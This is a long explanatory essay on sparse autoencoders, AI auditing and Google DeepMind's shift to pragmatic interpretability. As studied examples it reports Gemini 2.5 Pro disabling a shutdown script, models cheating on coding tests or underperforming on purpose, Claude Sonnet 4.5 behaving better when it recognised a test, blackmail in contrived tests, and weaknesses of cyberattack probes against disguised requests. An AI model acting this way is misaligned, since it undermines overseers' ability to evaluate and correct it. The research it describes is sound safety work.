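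The most powerful of these, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, was tenth in the ranking. It activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters and strongly on role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents activated on sarcasm.

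These labels suggested an explanation. GPT-4o had presumably learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. A probe could have separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but it would not have suggested that fictional characters were involved.

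Wang and colleagues also tested whether the latent could give early warning of misalignment. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment first appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active at 5%, or 300 incorrect examples, when misalignment scores were still 0%. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

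An obvious alternative is to read a sample of the data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. This works well when a reader can recognise a bad example, but less well for the subtly wrong advice in some of these datasets, and it would fail if the answers were too difficult for people to check. Warning signs in the model's internals would be much more useful in those cases.

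The researchers write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions. Their account is useful because they tried both, but it isn't a measured comparison. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues worked directly with activations and found that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction. So an SAE wasn't necessary to find this kind of direction, although it made the direction easier to interpret.

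Wang and colleagues also call their case relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could detect it reliably and had questions that brought it out. To see whether the method would work without that knowledge, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read through. They didn't know how well they could then identify which latents cause misbehaviour without a test for it.

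The main finding has held up outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied SAE model diffing to four open-weight models and again found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned ones nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for those most closely related to these latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

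Such steering results need a control, because a large enough push in any direction might disturb a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for comparing each intervention with a random one of the same size. The comparison is especially important when researchers try a thousand latents and report the ten with the largest effects.

### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

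*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., June 2025) proposed a way to reconcile SAEs' successes with their failures. SAEs usually lose to simpler methods at probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept at the start and the method has to detect, add or remove it. The paper places the successes in discovery, where the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline and learn that it is surprise. The concept can be familiar, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

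One of their examples, a study that Rajiv Movva led earlier in 2025, did compare SAEs with baselines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model label them. Each label served as a hypothesis about what drives the outcome. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly, counting phrases, or skipping the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva also co-wrote the position paper, so he was partly defending his own method. The study is good evidence that SAEs can find patterns in text, but it tested them on headlines and speeches in Congress, and detecting that an AI model is hiding something is harder.

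Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed latent matters less for discovery than for detection. If a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who only wants an idea can read the latent's label and then have all the headlines checked for protests by other means. This makes feature absorption, which leaves arbitrary gaps in what a latent detects, much less of a problem for discovery.

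Their explanation for the failures is less convincing. They point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier has less to use. But the DeepMind team had hoped that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar data because they ignored some of the information, and a loss of information alone doesn't show that this hope was mistaken.

The distinction also has exceptions. SAEs were good at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a known concept. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not on English-only data. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become useful for known concepts too, and that some readers will consider acting on known concepts the more important problem.

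By late 2025, Google DeepMind's team had come to much the same view. They described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised anyone who already knew what they wanted to study to build a dataset for it instead. If this view is right, the March 2025 probing result was a fair test of SAEs for studying known concepts, but provided little evidence about their use for discovery. However, Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the results they applied it to, so later results are a better test of it.

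### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, six months after the DeepMind decision. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is in a test), the rate rose to about 8%.

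The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, in effect a difference-in-means with one example on each side. SAE directions did not do better. This surprised DeepMind's team, which in 2024 would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like evaluation awareness.

SAEs did contribute to the audit. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations became more active during post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. The researchers also steered along these latents. The case therefore fits the distinction that Peng and colleagues drew, since SAEs helped to show what had changed, and a simpler method was at least as good for acting on it. The discovery was only a mild one, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and anyone reading its outputs could have seen the problem.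 But the latents helped to show that recognizing a test affected the model even when it wrote nothing about it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, supports the main point but suggests a smaller effect than DeepMind's account might. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influenced some of its behaviour. In one analysis, the researchers averaged the activity of the relevant features over each transcript and used the total to predict whether the model would misbehave. The predictions were better than chance, but the features explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour. The predictions were weaker still when the researchers used only the prompts. That version is more informative because activity in a prompt can't result from what the model writes afterwards.

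Anthropic also reports that across all its attempts to suppress evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 was usually better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and never much worse. So a rate of 8% doesn't mean the steered model was worse than its predecessors. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* notes that suppression increased misbehaviour only in some cases. Zvi's independent review of the system card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model had also improved in tests it couldn't have distinguished from ordinary use. So part of the improvement was probably real.

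Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a comparable real situation, so researchers can't check the 8% against a true rate. The steering vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of what the researchers saw. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. The team also mentions that several other vectors completely stopped the model from talking about tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. The result therefore depends on which vector the researchers choose.

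### SAEs in later system cards

Anthropic was still using SAEs in its audits in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its latents include ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over moral wrongdoing. The auditors estimated which latents most influenced a given action by calculating how sensitive the output was to each one.

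They also used SAE features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, an automated system regularly sampled the model's transcripts and checked them for features related to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The auditors had named all these concepts in advance, so this use isn't discovery, and probes could in principle do the same job. An SAE may still be convenient if it already has latents for the concepts and there is no labelled data for each one.

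Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly. Auditors have plenty of labelled examples of both, so they could use a probe to detect this distinction too.

One company's continued use of SAEs shows that its auditors find them worth having, which is evidence a benchmark can't provide. But companies write system cards to document a model's safety, so auditors have little reason to repeat an investigation without SAEs to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Reports also mostly mention the latents that proved useful. If auditors read 200 latents and four suggest a good hypothesis, the report will probably describe those four and leave out the time spent on the other 196.

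Auditors of a real model also have no list of its actual problems to check their findings against. They can confirm a problem they find by experiment, but if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is well-behaved or they missed its problems. These reports can therefore show that SAEs sometimes help, but not how often, or whether a method that takes fewer resources would have helped as much.

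### A comparison with known answers

AuditBench, which appeared in February 2026, provides both known correct answers and baselines for comparison. Marks, who had disputed DeepMind's probing test, and Arthur Conmy, who had signed the DeepMind announcement, both worked on it. The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Every combination of behaviour and training methods was used, which produced 56 models.

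The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
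|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | A direction for honesty is added to the activations | 22.3% |

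In the automated versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the answers. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than chat, because the agent used them too little or too unimaginatively.

The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general questions and listed the 50 most active latents at each token, after a language model had filtered out those that seemed irrelevant or incoherent. It helped little on any type of model. This counts against the claim that SAEs are especially suited to discovery, since the agent wasn't told what to look for and the best tools didn't use the model's internals.

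SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. With chat alone, the agent exposed a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the SAE tool raised this to 8. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed up with questions about policy. But two of the automated tools succeeded in 15 runs each, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, succeeded in 14.

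This model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the SAE's filter. Even if SAEs made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would arise by chance in a little less than one in a hundred comparisons, and there were 56 models to choose from. The relevant latents make pure luck unlikely here, but a single success is weak evidence of how well a tool usually works.

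Some failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool listed latents for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A person might have made better use of the same clue. Still, the result complicates the argument that flawed latents are harmless in discovery because researchers can check each idea. Checking takes effort, and an auditor's effort is limited. With two of the other tools, Sheshadri and colleagues saw the agent waste its effort on false leads and miss behaviours it would have found by chatting with the model.

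Prompting may also work better on the benchmark than it would in a real audit. The automated tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest type of model, no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. In a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

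More importantly, AuditBench didn't test SAEs the way that had worked best. The OpenAI researchers ranked latents by how much their activation had changed during fine-tuning, whereas the AuditBench tool listed the most active ones. A latent can be very active just because the conversation is about AI, and ranking by change would remove many of these. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, so they could rank by change in a real audit.

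SAEs have competitors in model diffing too. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In 2026, Elias Kempf and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, published *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

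## How Google DeepMind moved its effort

### What the March 2025 decision changed

Smith and colleagues cut back research on how SAEs work and how to train better ones, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. They were also pessimistic about two related methods: transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing one set of activations, and crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several layers or models. They doubted that any of these methods would transform interpretability soon, and thought it plausible that none ever would.

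The decision left some work unfinished. The team had been trying to remove latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which people often can't interpret. The usual penalty in a JumpReLU SAE does little to discourage them, because it depends only on how many latents are active on average. One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. The team added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency, which comes to 0.25 for the common latent but 0.005 in total for the 50 rare ones. This removed the very common latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, but the team hadn't tested whether the new SAEs were any better at probing or steering. One member told a reader that the team would probably have checked the idea further if it had continued with SAEs.

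The team's own probing result would not have justified the change by itself. Smith and colleagues thought that no single failure meant much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. They were more worried by how few clear successes there were after so much work. Suppose, for illustration, that SAEs would beat the baseline on 60% of tasks if they were a big step forward, and on 25% if they weren't. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance of a big step forward at 35% after one failure and at about 7% after four independent ones. But the real failures overlapped in their models, SAEs and researchers. If four of them provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance is 22%.

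Later in 2025, Neel Nanda gave three technical reasons for his disappointment with SAEs in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The first is that sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and an SAE can be sparse without being easy to interpret. A large SAE may have separate latents for Einstein, Feynman and many other male scientists, and each may absorb the information that the person is a man. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is representing gender then finds a list of names. The second reason is that SAE directions are imprecise. An SAE isn't told which concepts to look for, so the direction it learns tends to differ slightly from the one a researcher would get by targeting a particular concept. The third is that SAEs often lack the concept a task needs, or divide the activations in a way that doesn't suit the task, though Nanda allowed that the SAE's division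 might be truer to the model.

Smith and colleagues said they were speculating when they claimed that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Nanda told the podcast that he had written the announcement "slightly provocatively" to help the field shift, and that people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work. Because the announcement was partly meant to persuade, its judgement of the field deserves more caution than its experimental results. The claim of over-investment also becomes less true as researchers leave SAE work, and by the time of the interview Nanda thought the field had corrected a fair bit.

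Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They suggested finding and measuring the faults that limit SAEs on downstream tasks, and looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs that were good enough. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

The team said it could imagine returning to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on some of the core problems. It gave no number or date for either condition. Matryoshka SAEs had already made progress on one core problem, feature absorption, when the team moved away, so it is unclear how much more would have been enough.

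In the meantime, the team planned to work on model diffing, reasoning models, and model organisms of deception. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can study it.

### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change. It had given up on ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand a network completely or nearly so, and adopted pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever tools work on concrete safety problems. Nanda had told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance of it being a medium big deal.

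The team blamed its slow progress in 2024 partly on its metrics. It had entered SAE research to find out whether SAEs could turn any activations into something people could read. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about that question either way. It confirmed that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to large models, and it found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. But nobody knew what level of error would be low enough. For example, people can't tell whether an SAE could help to catch deception from the fact that a model keeps 90% of its performance when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) called these metrics "pretty mediocre".

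As a remedy, the team tied each project to a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. The auditing game with a planted goal, for example, is a proxy task for finding hidden goals in powerful future systems. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to the larger goal. Reconstruction error does not meet this standard because the team saw no clear safety goal that it tracks.

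Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions, but it would miss a model that lied without saying so. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at their task without making progress toward their goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

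Some projects begin with curiosity about a strange result, before anyone has a task in mind. The team sets a time limit for these, usually aiming for two weeks. Researchers may explore freely, but should step back every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for a proxy task to confirm their idea, preferably with someone from outside the project. The task can be as simple as predicting how a change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. If they can't find one, the team advises at most one extension, also with a deadline.

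If DeepMind had applied this rule to SAEs, it would have had to ask in early 2024 what they were useful for. It could have started answering without Gemma Scope's hundreds of SAEs, since the 2025 probing experiment used a single layer of one model. But an early failure would have been easier to dismiss, because SAE designs were cruder then and a believer could reasonably have blamed the training.

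The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, and its main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through maths problems on a computer when it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

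### The charge of chasing quick wins

A team with two-week deadlines may drift towards problems it can solve in two weeks. Google DeepMind's team granted that this objection might be right, because the most important discoveries may come from open-ended work that looks fruitless for months. Its members disagreed about how much of that work to do. They had also disagreed in March about how much weight to give the probing experiment.

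The team argued in its defence that curiosity-driven work appeals to many researchers and so already gets more than its share of effort. One more researcher would therefore probably do more good on a pragmatic project, even if some people should keep doing basic science. This argument depends on how many people were already doing each kind of work, which the team admitted it found hard to judge for ambitious interpretability.

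It also described the limit as a check-in. Researchers could continue if they still had ideas or saw signs of progress, and they could spend two weeks at a time on different approaches to the same hard problem. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new network architectures, would need longer periods. This is noticeably looser than allowing a single extension. Which version a manager enforces matters a lot, because someone who enjoys a project will rarely run out of ideas for it and could keep extending it under the looser one.

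The announcement includes a good counterexample to its own rule. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. In one project that Lindsey supervised, researchers started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is and explored it for a month or two. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, then used it to test whether strengthening the character makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team accepted that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task. It considered Lindsey's group a special case because the group has excellent judgement and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model. This exemption is difficult to apply fairly, because many researchers believe they have good judgement, even though most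 don't have early access to new models.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda considered a related objection: he was leaving too early, because SAEs will match probes in a year and far surpass them in two. He called this more or less unfalsifiable but said it could be true. His rule of thumb was that a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. He acknowledged that SAEs are already useful for discovery, so the case against them was about how much effort they deserved.

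The team also denied changing course to prove its worth to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Outsiders can't check this, but the team pointed out that people who didn't work at AI companies, such as Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach.

### Probes for Gemini

The clearest practical product of the new approach is a set of probes in Gemini, Google's commercial model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Four of the paper's seven authors had signed the March 2025 announcement, and Josh Engels had co-led the study of 113 probing tasks. The idea came fairly directly from the SAE work, in which the team's baseline, a linear probe, had done so well.

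Probes need little extra computation because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Having an equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service. But ordinary linear probes were not good enough for real use. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so a user can hide a harmful request in a large amount of code.

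The difficulty is turning the scores for each token into one score for the whole prompt. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 points higher than an ordinary token, the request raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by less than 0.001, too little for any threshold to detect. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring very high by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one that does, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

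Kramár and colleagues' solution is to average over short stretches of text and take the highest of those averages. Let s_j be the evidence of harm at token j and a_j the weight that the probe has learned to give that token, as in the attention probe described earlier. The score for the prompt is

$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

so each average covers ten tokens. A single accidental spike usually counts for less because of its neighbours, while a harmful sentence keeps the whole stretch high. The actual probe does this with ten sets of learned weights, and first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear.

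The table compares this "rolling" probe with some of the alternatives. For the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories to disguise them.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
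| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines these tests with six others. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all users are harmless. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

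In one passage, Kramár and colleagues claim that a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models they tested. Their main results don't support this, since that variant's weighted error was 2.50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%. The results better support their more modest claim that the best probes do about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two may work better than using either alone. When the rolling probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful 8% to Flash, the error is lower, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

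Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of them, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Drawing on these findings, Google has nevertheless put probes that detect cyberattacks into versions of Gemini that the public uses. It is hard to know how well they work there. Nanda said in 2025 that people had spent years trying to get past models' refusals but had had little chance to attack probes.

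The results qualify the linear probe's success in the March 2025 experiment, which had tested new disguises but not prompts hundreds of times longer than the training data. They don't show whether SAEs make worse detectors, because none of the classifiers in the main comparison used one. Starting with the simplest method was still a good way to find out where it failed, and it gave the researchers a specific reason to build something more complicated.

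### Tracing behaviour to training data

*GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists informal reports by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The first report, from 2024, was about SAEs, and so was the March 2025 report. In June 2026 the team published five more, none of them about SAEs. Three are about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

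Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examines which training stage gives Gemini its good and bad habits. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the finished models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that invites cheating, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the finished ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the later stages to matter more. The team now plans to try to improve Gemini's behaviour through SFT.

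The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning changed these behaviours little overall. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. That would require results from the pretrained models without SFT, which one commenter asked for. Another commenter suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the finding would reflect one company's methods more than language models in general. The team didn't extend the claim to other companies' models and warned that it might not hold for later versions of Gemini.

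One possible fix, if SFT is responsible, is to delete the bad examples from the SFT data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly, and examines seven possible explanations. It focuses on three traits that Gemini shows after SFT and other models don't: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Adding data worked better. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented documents describing its good traits, then on invented conversations that displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

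Researchers can compare the behaviour of models from different training stages without looking inside them. The team had prepared for such work in December 2025 by widening its scope to any work that either uses a model's internals or aims to explain its behaviour. So the team moved effort from SAEs partly to other uses of activations, such as probes, and partly to work outside mechanistic interpretability.

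The plans of March 2025 also led to results. The team built model-diffing agents that quickly show safety researchers how a new training technique has changed a model. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that several alignment projects at the company have already used these agents. The team also supervised a project on reasoning models, which found that a model without reasoning training can already backtrack and correct itself but is bad at judging when to. The researchers let that model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

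To study hidden information, Nanda supervised a project in which researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Several methods, including SAEs and techniques that used only the model's outputs, could recover the word a decent fraction of the time. SAEs were now one of several methods being compared, as the team had said they would be.

### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the team had called for pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind announced new interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 open models in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every model up to 27 billion parameters, whereas the first Gemma Scope had covered only some layers of its largest model. The team also fine-tuned a second version of each pretrained model's SAEs for the chat model, much as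 it had done in its probing experiment.

The team still described fundamental SAE research as deprioritised, even though it released Gemma Scope 2. It had stopped trying to improve the method, and the release mostly makes existing methods available to people who want to use them. Shah and Farquhar list it under tools and infrastructure, and say it is meant to enable outside researchers to study Gemma 3. As with the first Gemma Scope, such a release makes economic sense because a company pays for the training once and outsiders can then use the result cheaply.

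The suite also uses the Matryoshka method to correct flaws in the original, according to Endigest, a site that publishes automatic summaries. The team could therefore offer users an improvement it had singled out in March without doing further fundamental research of its own.

According to Endigest's AI-written summary, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. These figures need checking against DeepMind's own documents. If they are right, the team stored about five times as much data as it did for the first Gemma Scope. Storage is only a rough guide to computing power, and accounts differ on how much computing power even the first release used. The team's 2024 paper put it at just over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, but Nanda later said it was about as much as GPT-3's training. He may have been including trial runs.

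### How much effort moved

Shah and Farquhar, who lead DeepMind's AGI safety work, write that the interpretability team moved most of its effort away from SAEs. DeepMind has not published the team's headcount or computing budget for SAEs, either before or after March 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its AGI safety staff had grown by 39% in a year, but that figure covers all of its safety research.

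Six of the eight people who signed the March 2025 announcement also signed the call for pragmatic interpretability that December, together with Engels and Bilal Chughtai. This suggests that most of the team's SAE researchers changed subject rather than being replaced. Authorship doesn't show how they divided their time, however. A headcount for each team wouldn't show how much work went into each subject either, because Shah and Farquhar list the three SFT reports under a separate area called Deep Alignment, although the interpretability team wrote them.

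The team may also have put fewer people on SAE work while using more computing power for it. Gemma Scope 2 could have used more computing power than all of the team's earlier SAE research, even if only a few people worked on it.

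## How other researchers answered, and what those who stayed produced

Some researchers thought DeepMind's team was giving up on understanding too early, and others thought the field should never have put so much effort into it. They were responding to two decisions, one in March 2025 about SAEs and one in December 2025 about ambitious interpretability as a whole. Someone could easily agree with the first and reject the second.

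Anthropic's leadership went the other way almost at once. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was "doubling down" and aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. Anthropic had used SAEs to find about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He treated finding the rest as work still to be done, whereas Smith and colleagues doubted that there was a definite list to complete.

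### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field should scale down. They began by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, which overstates a decision about SAEs. Their main argument was that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

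Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do it too. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, since nobody claims that a single behaviour uses all of the weights.

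As evidence, they list methods that disappointed researchers. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer, barely changed when researchers randomized the weights in some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying one circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the team's explanation of the circuit was less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

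The list mixes different things, because saliency maps don't try to reverse-engineer a network. But saliency maps had done badly on much the same test that Heap and colleagues applied to SAEs in January 2025, when they found that random networks also produced plausible latents. So at least one problem with the evidence for SAEs was foreseeable, since researchers already knew to check their explanations against random networks.

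In a comment on the December announcement, Hendrycks claimed more broadly that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and pointed out that he had left interpretability off a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He blamed the outcome on the community's excessive deference to Chris Olah. Many readers disagreed, which surprised him.

Other researchers shared his doubts. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, written before the DeepMind decision, disputed that interpretability would help predict future systems or catch deceptive ones. One reader objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, but also thought that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. In December 2024, Daniel Tan explained that he was moving from mechanistic interpretability to more empirical safety work because he had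 learned little from the field about high-level questions, such as what a model's goals are.

However, predicting that an agenda will fail doesn't show that it was a bad investment. An agenda with a one-in-ten chance of success will probably fail, but it is still worth funding if success would repay the cost twentyfold. To show that the investment was a mistake, Hendrycks would need to argue that success was far less likely, or worth much less, than its supporters thought. The argument from complex systems bears on the chance of success. But it applies to every attempt to explain a network from its parts, so nobody in 2023 could have used it to predict which attempts would produce something useful along the way, as SAEs did in audits.

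Hendrycks's positive advice has held up better. He and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method he helped to develop, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to a high-level property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The linear probes and differences of average activations that beat SAEs in tests by DeepMind and other groups are closely related to this method. But an SAE's latent is also a pattern across many neurons, so the two approaches are less distinct than the article suggests.

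A reader of the article fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and found 15 latents specific to the new training. Thirteen of them looked very convincing but had almost no effect on the model's predictions when he removed them. He then grouped latents that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single latent. This is an informal result from one small model, but it suggests that part of the problem is reading latents one at a time.

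That August, Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, responded to the sceptics' arguments one by one in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He compares neural networks to living things, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that even biologists haven't given up. He also lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, including neural networks themselves and, before modern encryption, number theory. The list proves little, because it contains only fields that later succeeded.

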